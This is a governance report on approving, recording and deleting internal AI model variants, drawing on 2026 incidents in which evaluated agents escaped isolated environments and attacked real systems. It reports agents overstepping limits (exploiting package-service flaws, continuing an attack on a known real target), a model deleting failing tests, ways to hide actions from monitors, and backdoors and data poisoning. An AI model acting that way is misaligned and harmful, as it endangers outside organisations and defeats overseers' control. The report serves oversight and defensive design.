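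OpenAI's research model caused most of the damage. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, did not intend to release it, and gave only a few staff access. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on the isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages.

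Staff had chances to intervene after containment failed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that it had been taken over and took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI adds that incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the communication between agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

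Decisions to continue or restart the activity therefore deserve as much attention as the original approval. An approver who accepts weaker safeguards because the environment is sealed should have to decide again when there is evidence that it is not. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can pause or end such activity and who approves restarting it.

In tests, OpenAI also found that restoring ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. The company estimates that the monitoring of models' written reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. To measure a model's full ability, evaluators have to stop classifiers from blocking its work, but they can keep monitoring its reasoning and alerting the security team.

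In Anthropic's case, the containment failure was simpler. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment at Irregular, an outside testing partner, was connected to the internet. Neither company knew. Requiring a second person to approve the request to switch off classifiers would have helped only if that person had asked for proof that the environment was isolated.

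Safety training was not enough to prevent the models from causing harm, partly because the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but then rejected that conclusion. The internal model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison of the models.

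The incidents were also rare, which limits the value of spot checks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random one percent of the transcripts, their chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 6\%$$

Automated monitoring can cover every run, but the most useful check in this case would have been to test the network before the first run. Anthropic lists both measures among those that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

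The AI Security Institute (AISI) case looks most like a failure of approval. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and no agent broke out of its isolated environment. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An approval that expired on a set date, or whenever a more capable model arrived, would have forced someone to reassess the risk.

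Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The two rates are not reliably comparable, because some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models tested took no unsanctioned action. Approval for one model with classifiers off should therefore not extend to another model, even if the test and settings stay the same.

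OpenAI and AISI also found faults in the tasks themselves. OpenAI's evaluation has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among these 198. AISI reports that a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence both that the environment is secure and that the tasks are solvable.

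None of the three accounts identifies the person or body that approved the weakened safeguards. OpenAI describes its evaluation as routine, and AISI describes its settings as common practice in the field. This suggests that both used standard settings for a type of test instead of deciding on them each time, though neither account confirms this. AISI now wants staff to justify internet access before they grant it.

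Outside investigators do not fill this gap. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. As its title indicates, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on the agents. Sources differ on the period it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, while Redwood Research's report of the same title as METR's (2026) gives 26 June to 13 July. Only the longer period includes the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue.

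According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved and which safeguards were active. To learn about change control, the investigators would also need to know who approved those settings and what evidence that person had.

### One request, from purpose to deletion

In a hypothetical example, a company is preparing to release a coding model. Its evaluation team has 80 tasks that test whether the model can break into a simulated office network without human help. The company has decided to add safeguards if the model can complete more than 30 percent of the tasks.

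An engineer asks for a helpful-only variant. In her request, she gives the question she wants to answer, the parent checkpoint, the names of the three people who will use the variant, and a deletion date two weeks after its creation. The safety reviewer asks her to first try a smaller change, running the existing model with its cyber classifiers off. That model completes 12 tasks, fails 32 and refuses 36. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 15 percent, if it could do none of the tasks it refused, to 60 percent, if it could do them all. The company's limit of 30 percent falls within that range, so the reviewer accepts that the team needs the variant.

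Any deliberate removal of refusals needs two approvers from outside the team, even for a job like this one, which would use only 0.1 percent of the original compute. The safety reviewer and the head of research security approve training that removes refusals only for hacking tasks, and they require a test of the model's other refusals before the evaluation starts.

Before the training job runs, security staff try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. They find a route through a server that supplies software packages, close it, and repeat the test. If an outside partner hosted the environment, they would run the same test there. Another evaluator confirms that a person can solve each task by the intended method and corrects instructions that are unclear about which systems are in scope. The classifiers will not block the model's answers, but monitoring stays on, and an alert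 pauses the run.

The scheduler then creates the variant and encrypts its weights with a key that the company uses for nothing else. The three evaluators can send tasks to the variant through a logged interface but cannot download it.

On the fourth day, the monitor detects an agent trying to contact an address outside the test network. The firewall blocks the attempt, and the person on duty stops every run. The team finds that one task refers to a file missing from the environment. They add the file, but the evaluation can restart only after both approvers have read the alert and signed again. The variant completes 27 of the 80 tasks, or about 34 percent. The company decides to strengthen its safeguards before release, which it might not have done based on the first test.

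After two weeks, the interface stops accepting requests and the evaluators' permissions expire. The engineer asks to keep the variant for another month in case it proves useful. The reviewer refuses because the engineer has not named a test that needs it.

To delete the variant, the company first has to find every copy, which takes care. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face incident and locked their weights by 23 July, but on 29 July it identified and shut down another little-used checkpoint. In the example, the storage system lists five files from the approved job. Staff also search for the digital fingerprints of the weights, which Forethought recommends recording straight after training so that people can detect tampering. A fingerprint matches only exact copies, so staff also check the disks of every machine that ran the job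 and find a sixth file left behind by a crashed process.

They delete all six files and destroy the encryption key, which makes any encrypted backup unreadable. They check that nobody has used the variant to train another model, because that model would need its own review. The security team keeps the training data that removed the refusals in restricted storage. If the test had led to a real break-in, the company would have postponed deletion and isolated the weights for investigators, much as OpenAI moved its research checkpoints to restricted storage.

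Finally, someone from outside the evaluation team checks that the variant no longer loads from any recorded location, then signs the deletion record. Because this check cannot rule out unrecorded copies, the record also includes the access logs, which show whether anyone read the weight files while they existed.

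## Records of what was changed and proof of a variant's origin

A deletion record is useful only if a later reader can tell exactly which weights it covers and whether any other model came from them. If something goes wrong, that reader will also want to know why the company made the variant and what evidence the people who approved it had. None of the laws discussed earlier specifies what such a record must contain, so the one in this section is an illustration. Most of the tools for protecting it already exist, and some are used daily for ordinary software.

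### What a later reviewer needs

Published lists of what to record about a model cover only part of what is needed. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the catalogue in which Google registers its models. Each entry has a unique version identifier, an owner, dates, a storage location and a cryptographic hash, which identifies the exact file. A reviewer could find a model with these details but would need more information to judge the decision to make it.

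Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, add dataset versions, training scripts, the software environment, random seeds, hardware, test summaries and the permissions a model needs. In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne want logs to show who approved a deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. The record for an internal variant also needs fields for altered safeguards and an expiry date, which none of these lists include.

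Suppose the company that merged a coding specialist with its general assistant now wants a cheaper model to review code, so it trains a small student on the merged model's answers. The merged model passed its promotion tests but never had a full assessment, so the distillation falls in tier 2 of the illustrative approval scheme and needs two approvers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variant | Code reviewer CR-2, 8 billion parameters, with the hash of its files |
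| Starting weights | Small base model SB-1, with its hash |
| Teacher | Merge M-6 (70% assistant A-3, 30% coding specialist C-5), with its hash |
| Data | 400,000 coding questions with answers, and the name of the model that wrote each answer |
| Code | Exact version of the distillation script, software environment and random seed |
| Compute | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, against an approved limit of 7 × 10¹⁹ |
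| Purpose | Review code changes at lower cost than M-6 |
| Safeguards altered | No separate refusal training; same classifiers as M-6 |
| Candidates | Three, with different learning rates; this is the second |
| Tests | Complied with 11 of 330 harmful requests (A-3: 7, M-6: 10); made the safe choice in 93 of 100 agent scenarios (A-3: 95) |
| Approvers | Team lead and safety reviewer, for creation on 3 March and for promotion on 12 March |
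| Permitted uses | Code review by two teams; no starting of training runs, no use as a teacher |
| Expiry | 10 June, or earlier if a parent model loses its approval |

The compute entry uses the earlier estimate of about 2 operations per parameter for each token a model generates and 6 for each token in training. If the teacher has 70 billion parameters and its answers contain 300 million tokens, the total is

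$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) + 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{19}$$

This is a tiny amount for a frontier company, but an auditor can still check it against the cluster's logs.

Before training, the engineer records the variant's purpose, parent models, data, code and compute limit. The training system then adds the compute actually used and a hash of the resulting model. Test results and permitted uses are added to the record before the variant is promoted. If someone reruns a test later, the new result should go in a new entry, because a reviewer reconstructing the decision needs the figures the approvers saw. The reviewer also needs the approvers' reasons and any objections, which the full record would hold as attached notes.

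The record should include how many candidates the team trained, because that number affects how much weight the test results deserve. If a team trains ten equally safe candidates and submits the one that gave the fewest harmful answers in testing, that candidate's good score is partly luck.

Data are harder to record than code. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that people often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number, so the dataset's name alone may not show which data a model was trained on. They do not say whether a record should identify only the dataset or every example in it. Identifying every example takes more space and effort but can show whether a particular example was used in training.

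For distillation, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each sample, because a student model can inherit hidden traits from its teacher. The record would also show whether CR-2 had accidentally been trained on the output of a second teacher that nobody approved, as would happen if the company's software sent questions to an older model whenever M-6 was busy.

### How the lineage branches

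CR-2 takes its starting weights from one model and much of its behaviour from another. The full lineage looks like this:

```
Large base LB-1
├── fine-tuning ─────────────► assistant A-3 ───┐
└── reinforcement learning ──► specialist C-5 ──┤

▼

merge M-6

│ answers

▼
Small base SB-1 ── starting weights ──► code reviewer CR-2
```

CR-2's record needs to identify only SB-1 and M-6. M-6 has its own record, which identifies A-3 and C-5, and a reviewer can follow the links back to the two base models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes or distils a model, so that the signatures form a chain. If one ancestor has no record, the chain breaks, and a company could then treat all of that ancestor's descendants as coming from an unassessed parent.

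Without these records, it would be hard to connect the left and right sides of the diagram. Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence that one model derives from another: developer documentation that names the parent and the method, a comparison of the checkpoints, and authoritative third-party analysis. Comparing weights layer by layer could show that M-6 contains C-5, but it would not link CR-2 to C-5 because CR-2's weights started from a different base. The company depends on its own documentation for that link.

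### How a hash identifies a set of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight in a model file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

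A model usually consists of several files. If people signed each file separately, an attacker could combine a genuine weight file with an old configuration file that also had a valid signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing format avoids this by covering all the files at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation. The software hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. It can also compute one root hash for the whole model. In simplified form, for files $f_1$ to $f_n$,

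$$h_i = H(f_i), \qquad R = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, the vertical bars mean that the hashes are joined end to end, and $R$ is the root hash. To check a copy, a computer hashes its files again and compares the results with the manifest. At two bytes per weight, CR-2 takes up 16 gigabytes and M-6 takes up 140. A process that hashes one gigabyte per second would need 16 seconds for CR-2 and a little over two minutes for M-6. For very large models, several processes can hash different parts at once.

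The manifest has to cover more than the weights. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that a change to any file a model needs to run can introduce malicious behaviour. These files include the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the code that runs the model. System prompts need the same protection. For internal variants, the manifest should also include the safeguard settings, because switching off a classifier does not change the hash of any weight file.

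The company should compute the hash immediately after training, as Forethought recommends. CoSAI gives the same advice because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. If the company waited until release to hash the model, the altered version would become the official one.

A hash can also reveal what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. But a hash matches only exact copies, so it works poorly for finding stolen models that someone has altered. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash* describes a different technique, in which the developer trains a model to give set answers to secret prompts and can later send those prompts to a suspect model to check whether it is a copy.

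### How a signature ties approval to a person

A hash identifies the files but does not show that anyone approved them. For CR-2, the safety reviewer could sign as follows:

1. The record system writes a short statement that contains the root hash, the permitted uses, the expiry date and a hash of the full change record.
2. The reviewer reads the record and confirms her approval on a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret number called a private key.
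3. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for this exact statement.
4. Anyone in the company can check the signature with her public key, a matching number that the company has registered in her name.

She should sign the whole statement, so that the check fails if someone later changes "two teams" to "all staff". A signature on the root hash alone would show that she approved the files, but someone could reuse it for a purpose she never considered.

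The signature proves only that someone used her key. A thief who obtains a private key can sign malicious files, and CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to reduce this risk. A person or training system that needs to sign a model first proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, although an attacker who takes over the person's login could still request a certificate.

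### How an attestation ties weights to a training process

The reviewer's signature shows that she approved CR-2, but she did not watch the training and cannot vouch for how it happened. That requires an attestation, which is a signed statement about how a file was produced. For CR-2, the training service would hash SB-1, the data and the code as it read them, hash the finished weights, and sign a statement linking the inputs to the weights.

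The service has to sign with its own key, in an environment that the engineer cannot control. Otherwise she could train on one dataset and attest that she used another. Chaudhuri and colleagues require this independence for the stronger levels of assurance. They use "provenance" to mean a record that combines lineage, infrastructure details, and cryptographic signatures.

Training is harder to attest than an ordinary software build. It can run for weeks on specialised hardware, it often involves improvised steps, and some training libraries let staff feed new data or code into a job that is already running. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to capture what went in:

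| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The libraries that load data and save checkpoints log each use | The log refers directly to models and datasets | Staff may read or write files by another route |
| The company searches its general logs of file access | The logs cover every file | It is hard to match low-level entries to particular models |
| The job runs in a sandbox that blocks any input missing from a declared list | The record is complete | Every team has to work inside the sandbox |

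The sandbox is worth the inconvenience for variants with weakened safeguards or a powerful parent model. For small experiments, a company could rely on library logs and check them against file-access logs.

An auditor usually cannot verify an attestation by repeating the training, because weights are generally not reproducible, as the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes. Merges are an exception. A reviewer who has the parent models, the proportions and the code can recompute M-6 and should get the same hash if the arithmetic uses the same order and precision.

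Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that auditors could replicate exactly. They also consider storing the weights and other details at every training step, but expect this to create a storage bottleneck. If CR-2 took 600 steps, saving the weights at every step would take 9.6 terabytes, and doing so for a thousand such variants would take 9.6 petabytes. Hashes of all 600 checkpoints would take about 19 kilobytes. The company could therefore hash every checkpoint, keep only a few, and use the hashes to confirm that those are genuine, though it could not recover a deleted checkpoint from its hash.

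Signing intermediate checkpoints also helps detect tampering when training resumes after an interruption, since an attacker might have replaced the last checkpoint with a corrupted one. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer to sign every checkpoint of a long run on shared machines, though their signing tool left this off by default because it can slow the work.

### How a serving system refuses unapproved weights

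Hashes and signatures can block an unapproved variant only if a computer checks them before it runs the model. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check of this kind for ordinary software. It applies to every service on Borg, the system that runs the company's software, and is meant to stop any one employee from putting unapproved code into use. The rules require that several people review each code change and that an approved system build the program. They also protect a program's configuration from changes by one person alone.

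*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) describes a check in which each stage, such as the build, a security scan or a quality test, adds its own signed attestation. When someone tries to deploy the software, the system compares these attestations with the policy and blocks the deployment if one is missing. An attacker who takes over the security scanner still needs the other attestations.

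A server for model weights could apply the same method. When a team asks it to load CR-2 for code review, it would:

1. read the files, hash them and compare the results with the signed manifest;
2. check that the training attestation comes from an approved training service;
3. check that both approvers signed, that they had authority to do so, and that neither of them made the request to create CR-2;
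4. check that the approval covers code review by this team, has not expired and has not been withdrawn;
5. load the model with the approved safeguard settings, or refuse, and log the decision either way.

CoSAI recommends checking the weights immediately before loading them from disk into memory, because someone could alter the files after an earlier check. Banerjee and Aarne also propose repeating the check periodically while the model runs, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. For internal variants, repeated checks would also catch approvals that expire while a model is in use.

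Tan and colleagues propose a gate that can allow a model, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. Quarantine could let researchers study an unfinished variant on an isolated machine without making it available to other staff. The proposal mainly concerns models and software from outside suppliers, and Tan and colleagues have not yet published test results for it.

Google's experience suggests that companies should enforce such a rule early. Lees and Chuvakin report that Binary Authorization at first only logged violations, and staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rule on new projects after a brief trial. Lees and Chuvakin still recommend that organisations new to the method start with a trial period, so that teams can see what the rule would block.

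An insider who can copy CR-2 to a machine that doesn't perform the check can run it there without any signatures. To make this harder, the company could encrypt stored weights and release the decryption key only to servers that enforce the check. It could also separate control over the policy, the approvers' keys and the stored attestations, as Lees and Chuvakin advise for software, so that no single administrator can change all three.

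Model signing is less established than software signing. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that Google was still adopting signed records that tie each model to the system account that trained it. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Neither account describes a check that stops staff from running an unapproved experimental variant.

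### A log that insiders cannot quietly rewrite

Someone who runs an unapproved variant may try to remove the evidence afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. In a simple version, each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

$$L_i = H(L_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

If an administrator changes the entry for 3 March, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. She could recalculate them all, so someone outside her control needs a copy of the latest hash. The company could send it to an outside auditor every day, who could then detect a rewritten history without seeing the confidential entries. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storing training datasets on drives that can write data only once, which would suit change records too.

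Sigstore records each signing event in a log of this general type, so a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model under the company's name. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements the OpenSSF format, users can check a proof that a model's signature is in the log. A frontier developer would not want to publish the names of its experiments, but Maruseac and colleagues note that the format also works with a private Sigstore system.

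### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the weights have not changed since approval, but it is not evidence that they were safe when approved. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a fourth team that could only query the model did not.

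A complete record of the training data may not reveal that the data was poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI model given an exact description of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. The record would identify the dataset correctly, but a reviewer could read the whole dataset without noticing anything wrong.

Suppose that in late April another team discovers that C-5, the coding specialist, sometimes deletes tests that its code fails. CR-2's files still match their hash and its signatures are still valid, so the server would keep loading it until 10 June. According to the lineage records, C-5 was used to make M-6, which was used to train CR-2. The security team withdraws approval for all three, and the server stops CR-2 at the next periodic check. According to its record, CR-2 was tested on refusals and choices in agent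 scenarios, but not on how it handles failing code. The reviewers add a test for this before they consider approving CR-2 again.

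## What frontier developers have committed to, and where their change control failed

Frontier developers describe their controls in published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The companies wrote these frameworks mainly to catch dangerous new capabilities before a release. The frameworks give much less detail about the fine-tunes, merges and distilled models that staff make between releases.

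### Which internal changes the frameworks cover

Internal models mostly come under these frameworks when they are very capable or widely used. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. Models with Critical capability, which could open up new ways of causing such harm, also need safeguards during development. Only the Critical rule clearly covers a variant still in training.

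A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for internal practices that the law does not require.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a rule for promotion. Its September 2025 version extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits the company to restricting internal access to a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk, and to stopping development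 of a model whose risk is critical. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits for the systems the company deploys.

Two older frameworks called for a new evaluation once small changes had added up. In October 2024, Anthropic promised a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both rules limited how long a company could keep fine-tuning without a new evaluation, but neither required a test of each variant.

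OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers incremental updates and distilled models when their capabilities rise unexpectedly, and deployment changes that make an earlier assessment unreliable. Someone has to test a distilled model to know whether its capabilities have risen. A fine-tune that weakens refusals without raising capabilities would not meet the capability condition.

xAI's limits are easier to apply, but they have a different weakness. One requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In a hypothetical case, a fine-tune that raised the rate from 10 to 45 percent would still pass, because the limit takes no account of where the parent model started.

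Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on two recurring documents, which version 3.0 introduced in February and Anthropic kept in version 3.4, effective from 8 July. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the company's safety work. In April, for example, Anthropic replaced its goal of launching several ambitious research projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for those projects. The Risk Reports assess the danger from Anthropic's models with their safeguards in place, and the company said when it announced version 3.0 that it would publish one every three to six months. These reports can pick up gradual drift, because each one covers the models as they are at the time. They don't help with decisions about a single fine-tune, which staff may make, use and delete between two reports. Anthropic's clearest example of a gate on internal access remains the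 24-hour alignment review it held before staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

GovAI notes that the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

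Most of the companies leave decisions to senior bodies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews assessments and advises the leadership, which makes the decisions. A board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, and bodies "such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council" review and approve it, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). At Meta, senior decision-makers review the risk classification. xAI planned to name a person responsible for each main area of risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

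None of the five frameworks appears to name an approver for an individual internal fine-tune, or to require a record of its parent models, data and code. The companies mainly record their assessments, such as OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards, Google DeepMind's response plans and Anthropic's Risk Reports. An auditor could learn from these documents why a company accepted a risk, but probably not which variants its staff were using at the time.

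### A safety case for a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company has started to apply the guidelines internally, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by the journalist 卜 for a Chinese financial news site. No law requires them, and OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify them.

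One of the three claims a training safety case has to support is that the training will not teach the model to misbehave. The team reviews the data, repairs tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and adjusts the graders (the programs that score the model's answers) to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It also tracks whether the model recognises when someone is testing it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that this measure should have a threshold that blocks the run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor that reasoning.

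The team must also show that it can contain a model that misbehaves anyway. It uses checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the model works, and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. This test would have been relevant before the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents escaped through such a service.

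The remaining claim is that monitoring will catch misbehaviour in time. The monitors should miss as few known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to store transcripts of agents' activity during training, evaluation and internal use where nobody can edit them.

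Such a case differs from sign-off on a finished model in what reviewers can know.

| | Sign-off on a finished model | Safety case for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before staff or customers use the model | Before the run starts or continues |
| Main evidence | Tests of one fixed checkpoint | The data, graders, containment and monitoring, plus results from earlier runs and checkpoints |
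| Main uncertainty | Whether the tests cover how people will use the model | How the model will change during the run |
| Grounds for reopening the decision | A new version, new permissions or new test results | A new security flaw, or anything else that undermines the argument |

In the earlier example, a coding model could earn full marks by deleting failed tests. A release reviewer would have to notice this habit in the finished model, whereas a reviewer of the training run could find the fault in the scoring code before the model learned from it. The release review is still useful, because a sound training plan can produce a badly behaved model.

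OpenAI's approval procedure is more specific than anything in the older frameworks. It includes a "dissent report", in which someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The research leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case and any incident, and OpenAI wants performance reviews to take this into account.

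The separate vetoes matter because the research leader has an obvious interest in going ahead. Under this arrangement, the leader can stop the run alone but needs others to agree before it proceeds. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. He doubts that even the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, which would give reviewers more warnings to learn from.

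*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's guidelines contain one rule about lineage. Under this rule, developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers, so that they can remove its influence if necessary.

The proposal still leaves out most kinds of internal variant. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or external deployment. A small supervised fine-tune, a merge or an ordinary distillation job would not need a safety case, although each can damage a model's safety behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers part of what is missing. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before its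 release to outside users. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions. A helpful-only fine-tune that stays in the research environment would not get either review.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved a finished model for long-running tasks that a limited group of staff had started to use. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for limited use.

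The later pauses also affected training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | One workload at a time, under new controls |
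| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Announced on 18 August | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold on 18 August | On 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post Path to Astra |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September, after an escape on the 20th | On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began |

The September pause followed an incident in which a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped work on all of its most capable models, not only the training run involved. Such a broad stop is crude, but it makes sense when the fault is in shared infrastructure, because every variant in the same environment may be able to exploit it. The August pause was narrower. OpenAI notes that it did not halt all research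 and that some work resumed under stricter controls.

These cases show that the company was willing to accept delays, but the published accounts do not name the people who ordered the pauses or those who approved the restarts. OpenAI has committed to slow or stop development when it finds an unacceptable safety risk, which leaves the judgement to the company.

OpenAI has given more detail about stopping a single run. Under the August rules, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the model can keep acting for an hour. By November, OpenAI had also built a central control that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, so almost all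 the delay now comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

An automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have stopped the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because staff answered the 27 June alert and chose to continue. The August rule suits such a case better because it requires staff to stop unless they can show that the alert is false.

OpenAI's evidence for restarting training in October came largely from attacking its own systems. Teams of AI agents looked for ways out of the research environment and found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings. Some of these let agents escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet or communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found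 no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". It fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training.

There was less outside evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

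In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine models during training and internal use. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
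- Its reasoning would reveal an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors cannot detect an attempt. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

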